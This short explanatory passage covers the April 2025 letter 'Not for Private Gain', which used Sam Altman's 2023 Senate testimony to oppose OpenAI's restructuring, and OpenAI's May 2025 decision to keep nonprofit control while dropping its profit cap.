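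Public warnings are useful even if the speaker has mixed motives, because other people can quote them. In April 2025 a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked two state attorneys general to stop the company's restructuring. Their letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), relied heavily on Altman's own words. He had told the Senate in 2023 that nonprofit control, capped profits and an independent board kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and the group asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though it still dropped the cap on profits.
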